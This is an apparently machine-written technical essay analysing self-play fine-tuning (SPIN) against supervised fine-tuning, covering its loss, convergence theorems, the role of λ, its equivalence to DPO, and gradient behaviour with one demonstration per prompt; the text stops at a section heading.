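# Whether self-play fine-tuning can improve on supervised fine-tuning when both aim at the same demonstrations

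## What supervised and self-play fine-tuning train a model to do

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual way to turn a language model that continues text into one that answers requests. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more likely. Self-play fine-tuning uses the same collection but also trains the model to move away from its own answers to the same prompts. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first method of this kind, SPIN, and reported that it kept improving a model on which further SFT had stopped working. Both methods would be finished once the model's responses followed the same distribution as the collected ones, so it is hard to see how one could beat the other.

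### The model, the demonstrations and the supervised loss

A language model takes a prompt x and produces a response y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, p_θ(y | x), where θ is the model's adjustable parameters. For a fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and sampling means drawing a response at random from that distribution.

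A demonstration is a prompt paired with a response that developers want the model to imitate. The response may come from a person or a stronger model. Chen and colleagues refer to human responses, but their experiments used UltraChat, about 1.4 million dialogues that OpenAI's Turbo models produced. The theory treats each response as a random draw from a demonstration distribution, p_data(y | x), which gives the probability that the person or model would write response y to prompt x. Developers can't observe this distribution directly and typically have only one draw from it per prompt.

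SFT minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations:

> L_SFT(θ) = −E[ log p_θ(y | x) ], with y drawn from p_data

Here E is an average over prompts and demonstrated responses. Comparing this loss with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, shows what its minimum looks like. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's, taken over draws from the first.

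> KL(p_data ‖ p_θ) = E[ log p_data(y | x) ] − E[ log p_θ(y | x) ]
>
> = (a constant that does not involve θ) + L_SFT(θ)

Lowering the SFT loss therefore lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So if some setting of θ reproduces p_data exactly, that setting is optimal. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also notes this, and adds that reaching the optimum typically takes a great many high-quality demonstrations.

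KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The forward KL divergence, KL(p_data ‖ p_θ), penalises a model for missing what the demonstrations contain. The reverse KL divergence, KL(p_θ ‖ p_data), penalises a model for producing what the demonstrations do not contain. Suppose the demonstrations answer a prompt "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. A model that always answers "yes" has an infinite forward KL, because it gives no probability to "no", but a reverse KL of only log 2, about 0.69. A model that splits its answers equally between "yes", "no" and gibberish has a forward KL of about 0.41 and an infinite reverse KL.

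Minimising forward KL encourages a model to spread probability over everything in the target, while minimising reverse KL allows it to settle on one common kind of response and ignore the rest. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls these tendencies mode covering and mode seeking. Both divergences are zero at p_data, so the direction matters only if the model fails to match the demonstrations perfectly. In practice every model does fail to, and the direction can then make a large difference.

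### One iteration of SPIN

SPIN starts from a model that has already been through SFT and goes back to the same demonstrations. Call the model at the start of iteration t p_t. One iteration goes like this:

1. For each prompt x, sample one response y′ from p_t.
2. Pair y′ with the demonstrated response y to the same prompt.
3. Keep p_t as a frozen reference model and train a copy of it, p_θ, on the pairs, with the loss below.
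4. Put the newly trained model in the place of p_t, both as the source of new samples and as the reference, and start again.

Chen and colleagues give an example of such a pair. The prompt asks how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration replies that it has no access to current data and that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The SFT model's own response states flatly that 55% of commuters drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures that the authors suspect it made up. Training should make the first reply more likely relative to the second. The loss is

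> L_SPIN(θ) = E[ ℓ( λ · log( p_θ(y | x) / p_t(y | x) ) − λ · log( p_θ(y′ | x) / p_t(y′ | x) ) ) ]

where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic loss. Each logarithm is a log-ratio reward: how far the log-likelihood of a response has risen or fallen since the start of the iteration. The loss takes the demonstration's reward, subtracts the reward of the self-generated response, scales the difference by λ and shrinks as the result grows.

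At the start of an iteration p_θ equals p_t, so both rewards are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. Chen and colleagues set λ (β in their hyperparameter notes) to 0.1 for most of their training and raised it to 5.0 in the last iteration. With λ at 0.1, if training raises the log-likelihood of a demonstration by 5 and lowers that of the model's own response by 15, the gap of 20 is scaled to 2 and the loss falls to about 0.13. The loss is the same if the demonstration's log-likelihood falls by 5 and that of the model's response falls by 25, because it depends only on the difference. In that second case, the SFT loss on the demonstration increases by 5.

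### Where the two-player game lies

Chen and colleagues derive those four steps from a game between two players, a scoring function and a language model. The scoring function f(x, y), which they call the main player, should give high values to demonstrations and low values to the opponent's responses. The opponent is the language model, and its objective is to maximize the score f gives its responses minus λ times its KL divergence from p_t. The KL penalty stops it from moving too far from p_t at once.

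For any given f, the opponent's best reply has a closed form, proportional to p_t(y | x) · exp( f(x, y) / λ ). Solving for f gives λ times the log-ratio of the new model to the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's. Chen and colleagues therefore use only scoring functions of this form. The best reply to each one is the model p_θ in its log-ratio, so a single minimisation finds both the best scoring function and the next opponent, and updating the opponent only requires copying parameters.

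The loss ℓ is logistic because a linear loss would leave the objective with no lower bound, and continued training would drive the scores of the opponent's responses towards minus infinity. The logistic loss flattens out once the scores of a pair are well separated.

Chen and colleagues liken SPIN to a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates samples and a second learns to tell them from real data. In SPIN, the same model plays both roles, one iteration apart, and the opponent stays fixed while the main player trains. The paper also compares SPIN to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, but that comparison is looser. The rules of Go decide who has won, so human games don't limit how strong the program can become. In SPIN, winning means telling demonstrations from the model's own responses, which becomes impossible once both follow the same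 distribution.

### The likeness to direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on ranked pairs of responses. It raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the other, with both measured against a frozen reference model. With the logistic loss, the SPIN formula is the DPO formula from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), with the demonstration always as the preferred response. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes NVIDIA's toolkit for this kind of training, calls the two losses identical. The toolkit implements SPIN by labelling the demonstration "chosen" and the model's own response "rejected".

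The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive for DPO therefore applies here too. Each step raises the log-likelihood of the demonstration and lowers that of the self-generated response, with equal weight. This weight is largest when the model currently ranks the self-generated response above the demonstration, and it shrinks as the gap grows in the demonstration's favor. In the example above, it falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.12, before multiplying by λ. SFT only raises the demonstration's log-likelihood, with a weight that does not shrink.

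Chen and colleagues argue that the methods are nonetheless fundamentally different. DPO needs a dataset of preferences and does not by itself call for repeated rounds, whereas SPIN needs only demonstrations, resamples at every iteration and works with other convex, decreasing losses. These differences are real, but the difference in what the labels mean is more consequential. In DPO as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, human labellers compare two responses and pick the better one. SPIN treats the demonstration as the preferred response because of its source, without anyone judging whether it is better.

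SPIN can penalise a response that is as good as the demonstration. In an example from *FormulaSPIN* (2026), a paper on generating spreadsheet formulas, the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5 where the demonstration has SUM(A1:A5), and SPIN penalises the model's formula even though both compute the same thing. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, make the more general point that for a nontrivial share of prompts the demonstration may be no better than the model's own response, or partly worse, which makes the training signal ambiguous.

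How damaging this is depends on the goal. If the goal is to match p_data, it is right to label responses by their origin. A response that is equally common among the demonstrations and the model's samples will appear equally often on both sides of the comparison, and at the start of an iteration the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel on average. With one demonstration per prompt, they cancel only roughly, if at all, for any particular prompt. But if the goal is good answers, penalizing a correct formula is a mistake.

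### The puzzle, and three claims that are easy to confuse

Chen and colleagues, who introduced SPIN, prove that under certain conditions it stops changing the model only when the model's distribution equals p_data, which is also where the SFT loss is lowest. They conclude that a fixed target distribution "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model, and that exceeding it would require a target that changes. Li and colleagues likewise describe a "capacity ceiling" and conclude that this kind of self-play cannot keep improving a model indefinitely. Yet Chen and colleagues present SPIN as breaking the limit of SFT.

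A similar question arises outside self-play. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) examines why SFT on preferred responses does worse than reinforcement learning from human feedback (training against a learned measure of human preference), even though the two can be written as forward and reverse KL to the same distribution. So there is no obvious contradiction in two methods sharing an optimum but producing unequal results. But "SPIN improves on SFT" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

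Supervised fine-tuning and SPIN have the same ideal solution, p_data, provided that some setting of the model's parameters can reproduce p_data. This is a mathematical result, so no benchmark could overturn it.

Improving on SFT could mean that SPIN gets nearer to the same optimum with the data and training that people actually use, which is entirely possible. The SFT loss in the formula is an average over all of p_data, while a developer minimises an average over, say, 50,000 fixed responses and stops after a few passes. The Southampton answer shows that a model can go through SFT and still behave quite unlike its demonstrations. A theorem about where a method converges does not establish how near a short run gets to that point. Testing this would require training the same starting model on the same demonstrations, once with SFT and once with self-play, and measuring how well each result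 matches p_data.

One such measurement is held-out likelihood, the probability that the model gives to demonstrations it did not train on. It tracks forward KL, which SFT minimises, so using it means judging SPIN by SFT's own objective. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) links reverse KL to adversarial imitation, the family in which Li and colleagues place SPIN. A self-play model might therefore produce fewer responses that no demonstrator would write than an SFT model does, and still give real demonstrations a lower probability, so "nearer" has to be defined by a specific measure.

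SPIN's own training rewards can't serve as that measure. The reward measures how much a response's likelihood has changed since the last copy of the model, which is a poor guide to how likely the model is to produce that response. Wang and colleagues found that over the iterations, demonstrations kept a higher log-ratio reward than the model's own responses, even though the demonstrations' log-likelihood fell below that of the model's responses.

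The claim could also mean that SPIN scores higher on benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found that SPIN raised the average score over six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while one more pass of SFT lowered it to 57.23. More benchmark evidence would help test this version of the claim, especially runs by other groups and checks on how the scoring was done.

Higher scores do not establish a closer match to the demonstrations, because a model can answer better without matching them more closely. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. Ideally, a model would know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. A model that imitates p_data perfectly repeats the demonstrators' errors as often as they make them, so a model that has drifted away from p_data can outscore it if the drift happens to improve its answers. The ceiling that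 Chen and colleagues describe applies to a model that has reached p_data. Their run ended after four iterations, and the theorem does not limit what a model can score before it reaches p_data.

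## What the theorems prove about the shared optimum

Chen and colleagues prove two theorems about SPIN. Theorem 5.2 identifies the model at which the method can stop changing, and Theorem 5.4 gives a formula for the model that one perfectly executed iteration would produce. Neither theorem shows that repeated iterations reach the demonstration distribution. At λ = 0.1, which Chen and colleagues used for most of their run, the formula implies that perfectly executed iterations would move the model further and further from that distribution.

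### Theorem 5.2 and its assumptions

Theorem 5.2 needs three things to be true:

1. Some setting of the model's parameters reproduces p_data exactly.
2. The loss is the true average over prompts, demonstrations and samples, which no finite dataset provides.
3. The function ℓ is convex, never increases and has a negative slope at zero.

The logistic loss, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), the exponential loss e^(−z) and the linear loss 1 − z all meet the third condition.

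The theorem proves that if p_t equals p_data, it minimises the SPIN loss for every λ, and that otherwise there is some λ for which it does not.

In their closing discussion, Chen and colleagues write that the process converges if and only if the model matches p_data. That is stronger than Theorem 5.2, which establishes that p_data is a resting point but leaves open whether nearby models move towards it. A ball balanced on top of a hill is also at rest, but it rolls away if placed slightly to one side. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes SPIN as using self-generated data to recover a policy (a model seen as a rule for choosing responses) at the level of the demonstrations. This accurately describes the aim, but whether SPIN achieves it depends on λ and on the training.

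### Why a matching model stays where it is

Write R(y) for the log-ratio reward of a response without the factor λ, and z for λ times R(y) − R(y′), the quantity inside ℓ. Suppose the model already matches the demonstrations. The demonstration y and the sample y′ are then independent draws from the same distribution, so every pair is as likely to turn up in one order as in the other. Swapping the order turns z into −z, and the loss becomes

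> L = E[ ½ ℓ(z) + ½ ℓ(−z) ]

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function at two points is at least its value at their midpoint. The midpoint here is zero, so L can't be lower than ℓ(0). The unchanged model reaches this minimum because all its log-ratios are zero.

The published proof then concludes that the next model equals the current one. That step needs the minimum to be unique, which the three assumptions don't guarantee. The minimum is unique with the logistic loss because that loss is strictly convex, so the average of ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) is greater than ℓ(0) unless z is zero. If z is zero for every pair, the probability of every response changes by the same factor from the current model to the next. Since probabilities add up to one, that factor must be 1.

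By contrast, the hinge loss's values at z and −z average exactly 1 for any z between −1 and 1, so with λ at 0.1 a model could change the relative log-likelihood of two responses by up to 10 without raising the loss. The linear loss is the same for every model, including p_data. Theorem 5.2 remains true in both cases, but p_data is only one of many minima, and neither loss keeps the model there.

### Why any other model can be improved

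For the second half, Chen and colleagues compare the current model with one particular rival, p_data itself. Let g(λ) be the loss that p_data would have in the current iteration. At λ = 0 the log-ratios count for nothing, so g(0) equals ℓ(0), the loss of the unchanged model. The slope at that point is

> g′(0) = ℓ′(0) · [ KL(p_data ‖ p_t) + KL(p_t ‖ p_data) ]

The bracket is the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences, which is positive whenever the two distributions differ. Since ℓ′(0) is negative, g initially decreases. Therefore, p_data has a lower loss than p_t for every λ between zero and some threshold λ₀, so p_t is not the minimum.

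The proof gives no value for λ₀, which depends on both distributions. Suppose, for example, that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. Demonstrators give A 70% of the time, so p_data = (0.7, 0.3), and the current model gives it 60% of the time, so p_t = (0.6, 0.4). With the logistic loss, p_data has a lower loss than p_t for λ up to about 2.03, so λ₀ is about 2.03 here. The proof therefore covers λ = 0.1 in this case but not λ = 5.0, the value in the last iteration of the original run.

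The gap arises because the first assumption guarantees only that the model family contains p_data, not that it contains anything between p_t and p_data. At a high λ, p_data may be too far from p_t to have a lower loss. The restriction disappears if the family includes intermediate models. The model proportional to p_t^(1−s) · p_data^s lies a fraction s of the way from p_t to p_data. Its log-ratios are s times those of p_data, up to a constant that cancels, so its loss is g(λs). For any λ, this is below ℓ(0) when s is small enough. A large language model can almost certainly take such a small step, so needing a "suitably chosen" λ hardly limits this half of the theorem in practice. The choice of λ matters far more for where the next model ends up.

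### The exact next model

Theorem 5.4 applies to the logistic loss. To derive it, take any two responses u and v to the same prompt. They can appear as a training pair in two ways:

- u is the demonstration and v the sample, with probability a = p_data(u) · p_t(v);
- v is the demonstration and u the sample, with probability b = p_data(v) · p_t(u).

Let z be the score of u minus the score of v. These two cases contribute a · ℓ(z) + b · ℓ(−z) to the loss. The derivative of this expression is (−a + b·e^z) / (1 + e^z), which is negative below z = log(a/b) and positive above it. The best difference in scores is therefore

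> z = log(a/b) = log( p_data(u) / p_t(u) ) − log( p_data(v) / p_t(v) )

One scoring function achieves this for all pairs at once, f(y) = log( p_data(y) / p_t(y) ), plus any term that depends only on the prompt. In SPIN the score must also equal λ times the log-ratio of the new model to the old one. Setting the two equal and dividing by λ gives the theorem:

> p_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ p_t(y | x) · ( p_data(y | x) / p_t(y | x) )^(1/λ)

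The theorem requires that some setting of the parameters produces this distribution, which is a separate assumption from the one about p_data.

The ideal scores measure how much more common each response is among the demonstrations than among the model's samples, so they do not depend on λ. The value of λ determines only how far the model must move to produce those scores. If a demonstration's ideal score is 20 higher than that of the model's own response, the exact next model must shift their relative log-likelihood by 20 at λ = 1, by 4 at λ = 5 and by 200 at λ = 0.1.

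Chen and colleagues also show that the lowest loss any scoring function can reach is log 2 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure of mismatch) between the pairs in their true order and the same pairs swapped. In the two-response example, the loss starts at 0.693 and can fall only to 0.682, so a perfect iteration reduces it by 0.011.

### Which values of λ lead to the target

The odds of one response against another give a simple way to follow the update over several iterations. For responses u and v, let D_t be the log-odds under p_data minus the log-odds under p_t. Taking the logarithm of the formula in Theorem 5.4 shows that one exact iteration adds D_t/λ to the model's log-odds, which leaves a gap of

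> D_{t+1} = (1 − 1/λ) · D_t

At λ = 1 the factor is zero, and the model reaches p_data in a single iteration. Above 1 the factor is between zero and one, so the model approaches p_data from one side. Between ½ and 1 the factor is between −1 and zero, so the model overshoots p_data on each iteration, but by less each time. At exactly ½ the model alternates between two positions indefinitely, and below ½ each overshoot is larger than the last. Exact iterations therefore converge only if λ is greater than ½.

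In the two-response example, the model starts with a probability of 0.60 for response A and the target is 0.70.

| λ | Gap multiplied by | Probability of A after one exact iteration | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.99 | nearly 0 |

With λ at 0.1, a model that slightly underuses A moves to using it almost always, and then to using it with a probability below one in a quadrillion. The original run had three iterations at 0.1 and one at 5.0. If each had reached its exact minimum, the gap in log-odds would have grown to 583 times its starting size, on the other side of the target, and the final model would have answered A practically every time.

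Chen and colleagues note that a smaller λ produces a larger change and that raising λ near the end makes training more stable, both of which follow from the formula. They also observe that the update raises the probability of responses that are less likely under the model than in the demonstrations. They say this further confirms convergence to p_data, but it doesn't, because an update in the right direction can still overshoot, for example by being nine times too large.

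For λ of at least 1, Li and colleagues prove in an appendix that the KL divergence from p_data shrinks geometrically. The exact next model is a weighted geometric average of p_t and p_data, so its forward KL is at most (1 − 1/λ) times the previous one. At λ = 5, the KL falls by at least a fifth per iteration. Convergence is guaranteed but slow, since shrinking the gap in log-odds by 90% would take 11 iterations.

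The main guarantee in the same paper, a bound that falls with the square root of the number of iterations, does not fill the gap below ½. It assumes a linear loss and bounded rewards, but SPIN's rewards are unbounded. It also applies to the average of the models from all iterations, whereas in practice people use the last one, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In the row for λ = 0.5, for example, the model alternates between 0.60 and 0.78 and never gets closer to 0.70, even though the average of those two numbers is 0.69.

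At best, exact SPIN reaches p_data in one iteration, at λ = 1. A single round of exact SFT also reaches p_data, from any starting model and with no λ to choose. If SPIN does better than SFT in practice, the reason must be something these theorems don't cover.

### How far real training is from the exact minimum

The original run did not swing between extremes, which is good evidence that it came nowhere near the exact minima. Its first iteration went twice through 50,000 pairs in batches of 64, or about 1,560 updates, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Such a short run at such a low learning rate moves the model roughly in the direction that the loss favours, but only a small part of the way to the exact minimum that the formula in Theorem 5.4 describes.

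In such a run, λ also has a different role from the one in the theorem. The gradient at the start of an iteration is proportional to λ, but a small λ doesn't necessarily make training slow, because Chen and colleagues used RMSProp. This optimiser divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, which largely cancels a constant factor. λ still controls how quickly a pair's weight in the gradient falls as the difference in log-ratios grows. The weight halves from its initial value at a difference of about 11 when λ = 0.1, and at 0.22 when λ = 5. Raising λ to 5 in the last iteration therefore keeps the model close to where it already is.

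In the last iteration of the original run, the average benchmark score rose by only 0.19 points, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had reached a limiting point. But they had raised λ fiftyfold for that iteration and cut the learning rate to one fifth in the iteration before. Either change would make the steps smaller, whether or not the model was close to p_data.

Longer training would not make the theorem apply either, because the loss on a real dataset has a different minimum. The derivation of Theorem 5.4 balances the two orders in which the same responses can appear. With one demonstration and one sample per prompt, and responses hundreds of words long, each pair appears in only one order, so its loss keeps falling towards zero as the difference in scores grows without limit. A sufficiently flexible model that minimised this loss exactly would separate its training pairs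 completely instead of settling at the distribution in the theorem. SFT has a similar problem, because with one response per prompt its loss is lowest when the model gives that response a probability of 1. In both cases, the useful result depends on stopping early and on what the model generalises from one prompt to another.

NVIDIA's *Model Alignment by Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN)*, a guide to the company's implementation, reports that a λ of 0.1 worked well in the first iteration but that later iterations quickly overfitted. Raising λ helped, though not enough to make a second iteration worthwhile. This fits the formula, in which a low λ allows very large moves and a higher one restrains them. But overfitting to a fixed set of pairs is a different failure from the swings in the table, so this is not a test of Theorem 5.4.

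The original implementation departs from the theorem in one more way. From the second iteration on, Chen and colleagues trained on the new samples together with those from the iteration before. The samples then come from a mixture m of the last two models, while the reference model is still p_t. Repeating the derivation with m in place of p_t as the source of samples gives

> p_{t+1} ∝ p_t · ( p_data / m )^(1/λ)

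Suppose p_t has just reached p_data but the previous model had not. The mixture then differs from p_data, and the exact update moves the model away from its target. The method stops changing the model only when both of the last two models match p_data. Theorem 5.2 therefore describes the algorithm as printed, but not quite the one used in the experiments. NVIDIA's version leaves out the older samples and is closer to the theorem in this respect.

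### Does the loss become constant at the target?

Several later papers claim that the SPIN loss fails at the point where Theorem 5.2 says training stops. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *SPACE* that when the generated response equals the demonstration, the two log-ratios cancel and every choice of parameters gives the same loss. They use this to explain why scores fell in the later iterations of their own SPIN runs. *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, by Wang and colleagues, makes the same argument, and both papers use it to justify changing the objective.

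The argument is correct for a single pair. If y and y′ are the same text, z is zero for every model and the loss is log 2. Such pairs could be common in tasks with short, fixed answers. If each prompt has only one acceptable response and the model always gives it, the whole loss is constant. A constant loss has a gradient of zero, so these pairs don't change the model, but they also don't counteract changes from other sources.

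In open-ended tasks, a model can match the demonstrators' distribution and still give different responses. If both choose A 70% of the time, two independent draws, one from each, differ in 42% of pairs. In half of those pairs the demonstrator chose A, and in the other half the model did. A model that moves away from 70% does better on one half and worse on the other. Under the logistic loss, which SPIN uses, the harm outweighs the improvement by the Jensen argument above, and p_data is the only minimum. Under a linear loss, the two would cancel exactly and the objection would hold.

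One proof in the *SPACE* paper explicitly goes from equal distributions to equal responses, inferring y = y′ from the assumption that the model has converged to p_data. This substitution is harmless for the paper's own objective, which adds a term for demonstrations to a separate term for samples, so it doesn't matter which sample is paired with which demonstration. The pairing matters in SPIN because ℓ acts on the difference between the demonstration's term and the sample's term.

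The paper also prints a different formula for the SPIN loss. In place of ℓ applied to the difference between the scaled log-ratios, it has one ℓ for the demonstration minus another for the sample:

> E[ ℓ( λ·R(y) ) − ℓ( λ·R(y′) ) ]

This formula is not the loss that Chen and colleagues define, which *Triplets Better Than Pairs* gives correctly. The objection would be right if it were, because once y and y′ follow the same distribution, the two averages are equal and the loss is zero for every model. The *SPACE* paper counts staying at p_data after reaching it as an advantage of its own method over SPIN. But SPIN with the logistic loss also stays there, at least when all samples come from the latest model.

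Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *IRIS* that once the model equals p_data, the reward gap vanishes for all pairs and the objective becomes a constant independent of the parameters. The gap does vanish while the model is unchanged, but this is equally true at the start of every iteration, however poor the model is. It only gives the loss at the current parameters. The objective is not constant even when the model equals p_data, because the logistic loss rises when the parameters change.

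Liao and colleagues' further claim, that the training signal weakens as the model approaches p_data, is better supported. Suppose the model in the example has reached 0.70 and then drifts to 0.80. The loss rises by 0.015 at λ = 1, but by only 0.00015 at λ = 0.1. The loss on each pair also goes up or down depending on which response happened to be the demonstration. At λ = 0.1, about 13,000 pairs for this one prompt would be needed to make the random error in the average loss as small as the rise.

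A low λ also amplifies the effect of chance on the minimum. If training uses 100 pairs for this prompt after the model has matched the data, about 42 of them will contain both responses, ideally 21 in each order, but the split will rarely be even. With a typical imbalance (one standard deviation), the probability of A at the exact minimum for those 100 pairs would move from 0.70 to 0.98 or 0.10 at λ = 0.1, but only to 0.71 or 0.69 at λ = 5. So SPIN could well be unstable near its target, but this would be because a small λ magnifies sampling noise, and using more samples or a larger λ could be enough to fix it.

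Actual runs also seem unlikely to get close enough to p_data for any of this to apply. Li and colleagues found that the size of the gradient fell from around 10⁴ to around 10⁻⁴ during SPIN training. The logistic loss produces a gradient near zero when the model already separates nearly all of its training pairs by a wide margin, which is different from the vanishing signal in the objection. A model that matched its demonstrations could not separate the two responses in a pair, so each pair would keep about its full initial weight, and the gradient of a small batch would be noisy and well above zero.

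## Why methods with the same optimum can end at different models

At the start of each iteration, SPIN's average gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by a constant. Any difference between the two methods must therefore come from later updates, how developers sample the model's responses, or the limits of real datasets and models.

### The first update has the same expected direction

The gradient of log p_θ(y | x) with respect to the parameters is the direction that makes response y more likely fastest. Statisticians call it the score. Averaged over a model's own samples, the score is zero:

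> Σ_y p_θ(y | x) · ∇ log p_θ(y | x) = Σ_y ∇ p_θ(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities of all responses add up to one however the parameters change.

At the start of an iteration p_θ equals p_t, so every pair has z = 0, where the logistic loss has slope −½. The expected gradient is therefore

> ∇L_SPIN = −(λ/2) · ( E[ ∇ log p_θ(y | x) ] − E[ ∇ log p_θ(y′ | x) ] ) = (λ/2) · ∇L_SFT

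The average over y′ is zero because the model itself generates y′. In the two-response example, the model produces A with probability 0.60 and the demonstrators produce it with probability 0.70. If the log-odds of A is the only parameter, the score is 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B. The score therefore averages 0.10 over the demonstrations and zero over the model's samples.

Subtracting the score of a self-generated negative leaves the average unchanged but adds noise. In this example, it raises the variance from 0.21 for one demonstration's score to 0.45. Using the same prompt for both responses doesn't reduce the noise, because the sample's score averages zero for every prompt and is therefore uncorrelated with the demonstration's.

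This identity is older than SPIN. Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, studied noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model to tell data from artificial noise. He proved that if a copy of the model, renewed after every update, generates the noise, the expected gradient is half that of maximum likelihood, which is the SFT objective.

Contrasting data with noise is useful for models whose probabilities do not automatically add up to one, because calculating the total can take too much computation. Language models don't have this problem, since they normalise the probabilities of each token. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes SPIN's samples as estimating a total that is always 1. Its Theorem 2.4, "(Linear) SPIN is SFT", covers a variant with a linear loss and fresh samples at every update.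 This variant has the same expected gradients as SFT throughout training, whatever the model class.

### Where the gradients part

SPIN samples only once per iteration, so the identity is exact only for the first update. After that, the model has changed but the samples have not. While λ times the difference in log-ratios is small, expanding the logistic loss shows what the stale samples do:

> (2/λ) · L_SPIN ≈ constant + KL(p_data ‖ p_θ) − KL(p_t ‖ p_θ) + (λ/4) · E[ (R(y) − R(y′))² ]

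The first KL divergence is the SFT objective. The second is subtracted, so the loss falls as the model moves away from p_t, the previous model. This second divergence has zero slope at p_t, by the earlier identity, but grows with the square of the distance from p_t. The squared term in the loss restrains this movement, but only weakly when λ is 0.1.

In the example, the SFT gradient reaches zero when the model's probability of A is 0.70. With λ at 0.1, SPIN's gradient at that point is still about 90% of its starting value, and all of it comes from the push away from p_t.

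That push could explain how SPIN raises benchmark scores without bringing the model closer to the demonstrations. It exaggerates whatever distinguishes the demonstrators from the model. Theorem 5.4 implies that if demonstrators use a response twice as often as the model does, an exact iteration at λ = 0.1 multiplies the response's relative odds by about 1,000. If A is the correct answer, a run that overshoots to 0.85 is right more often than the demonstrators, who are right 70% of the time, but if A is only a habit of style, the same overshoot makes the model overuse it.

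Three other features of real runs also break the identity.

SPIN gives a pair less weight as the model learns to separate the demonstration from the sample, so training increasingly concentrates on prompts where the two are still hard to tell apart.

**Temperature.** Developers often sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The samples no longer follow p_t, and their scores do not average to zero. At a temperature of 0.5, the model in the example produces A 69% of the time, and the expected push towards A shrinks from 0.10 to 0.008. If the model always gives its most likely answer, the push becomes −0.30, and training makes A less likely even though the model already produces it too rarely. In their experiments, Swamy and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1 and rescaled the model's outputs by the same temperature in training, which avoids the mismatch.

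A mismatch could also be useful. If SPIN trains on samples drawn at temperature 0.5, the model in this example stops changing when 70% of those samples are A, which makes its probability of A at temperature 1 only 0.60. This model would imitate the demonstrators better than an SFT model if people also used it at temperature 0.5, but worse if they used it at temperature 1.

**Older samples.** The official SPIN code takes half its negatives from the previous iteration, as Alami, Abubaker and colleagues note in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024). These samples push the model away from where it was one iteration earlier, rather like momentum. If the probability of A has risen from 0.60 to 0.65, the expected push towards A is 0.075, compared with 0.05 for SFT.

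### One demonstration per prompt

With one response per prompt, both methods fail if their losses are minimised exactly, but in different ways. SFT memorises its demonstrations, and SPIN widens the gap between the two responses in each pair without limit.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training with the DPO loss can converge to when no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. The loss approaches its lower limit whenever the rejected responses approach zero probability and each preferred response keeps some probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to responses that appear nowhere in the training data. SPIN uses the same loss, so this result applies to it too. A larger λ can slow the shift in probability but does not change the end result.

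*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* compares DPO with SFT in an example with three responses. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and y₃ none, and the only training pair prefers y₁ to y₂. Any model that gives y₂ zero probability and y₁ more than zero minimizes the DPO loss, however much probability it gives y₃. SFT on y₁ alone has one optimum, which gives y₁ a probability of 1. In SPIN, y₁ would be the demonstration and y₂ the model's old answer. SPIN can therefore produce a model that fails by giving answers like y₃, which are neither, whereas a model trained with SFT fails by repeating the demonstration.

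Giving each response its own parameter is unrealistic, since a language model shares its parameters across all prompts. Fisch and colleagues argue that this assumption is still closer to practice than it looks, because models have billions of parameters and datasets usually have only one or a few comparisons per prompt. Other work on DPO finds the same weakness. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that the loss is lowest when the rejected response has a probability close to zero, regardless of the preferred response's probability. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that both responses can lose probability while their ratio improves.

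In a DPO run plotted in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected response's falls throughout. The paper's analysis suggests that such a decline is more likely when the two responses are similar. If this holds for SPIN, the risk should grow as the model improves, because its samples come to resemble the demonstrations.

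Resampling gives SPIN some protection that DPO on a fixed dataset lacks. If one iteration moves probability to a new kind of bad response, the next iteration will probably sample some of those responses and lower their probability. But this protection works only between iterations, and because SPIN takes only one sample per prompt, it can easily miss a fault that is rare on any one prompt.

### When no setting of the model matches the demonstrations

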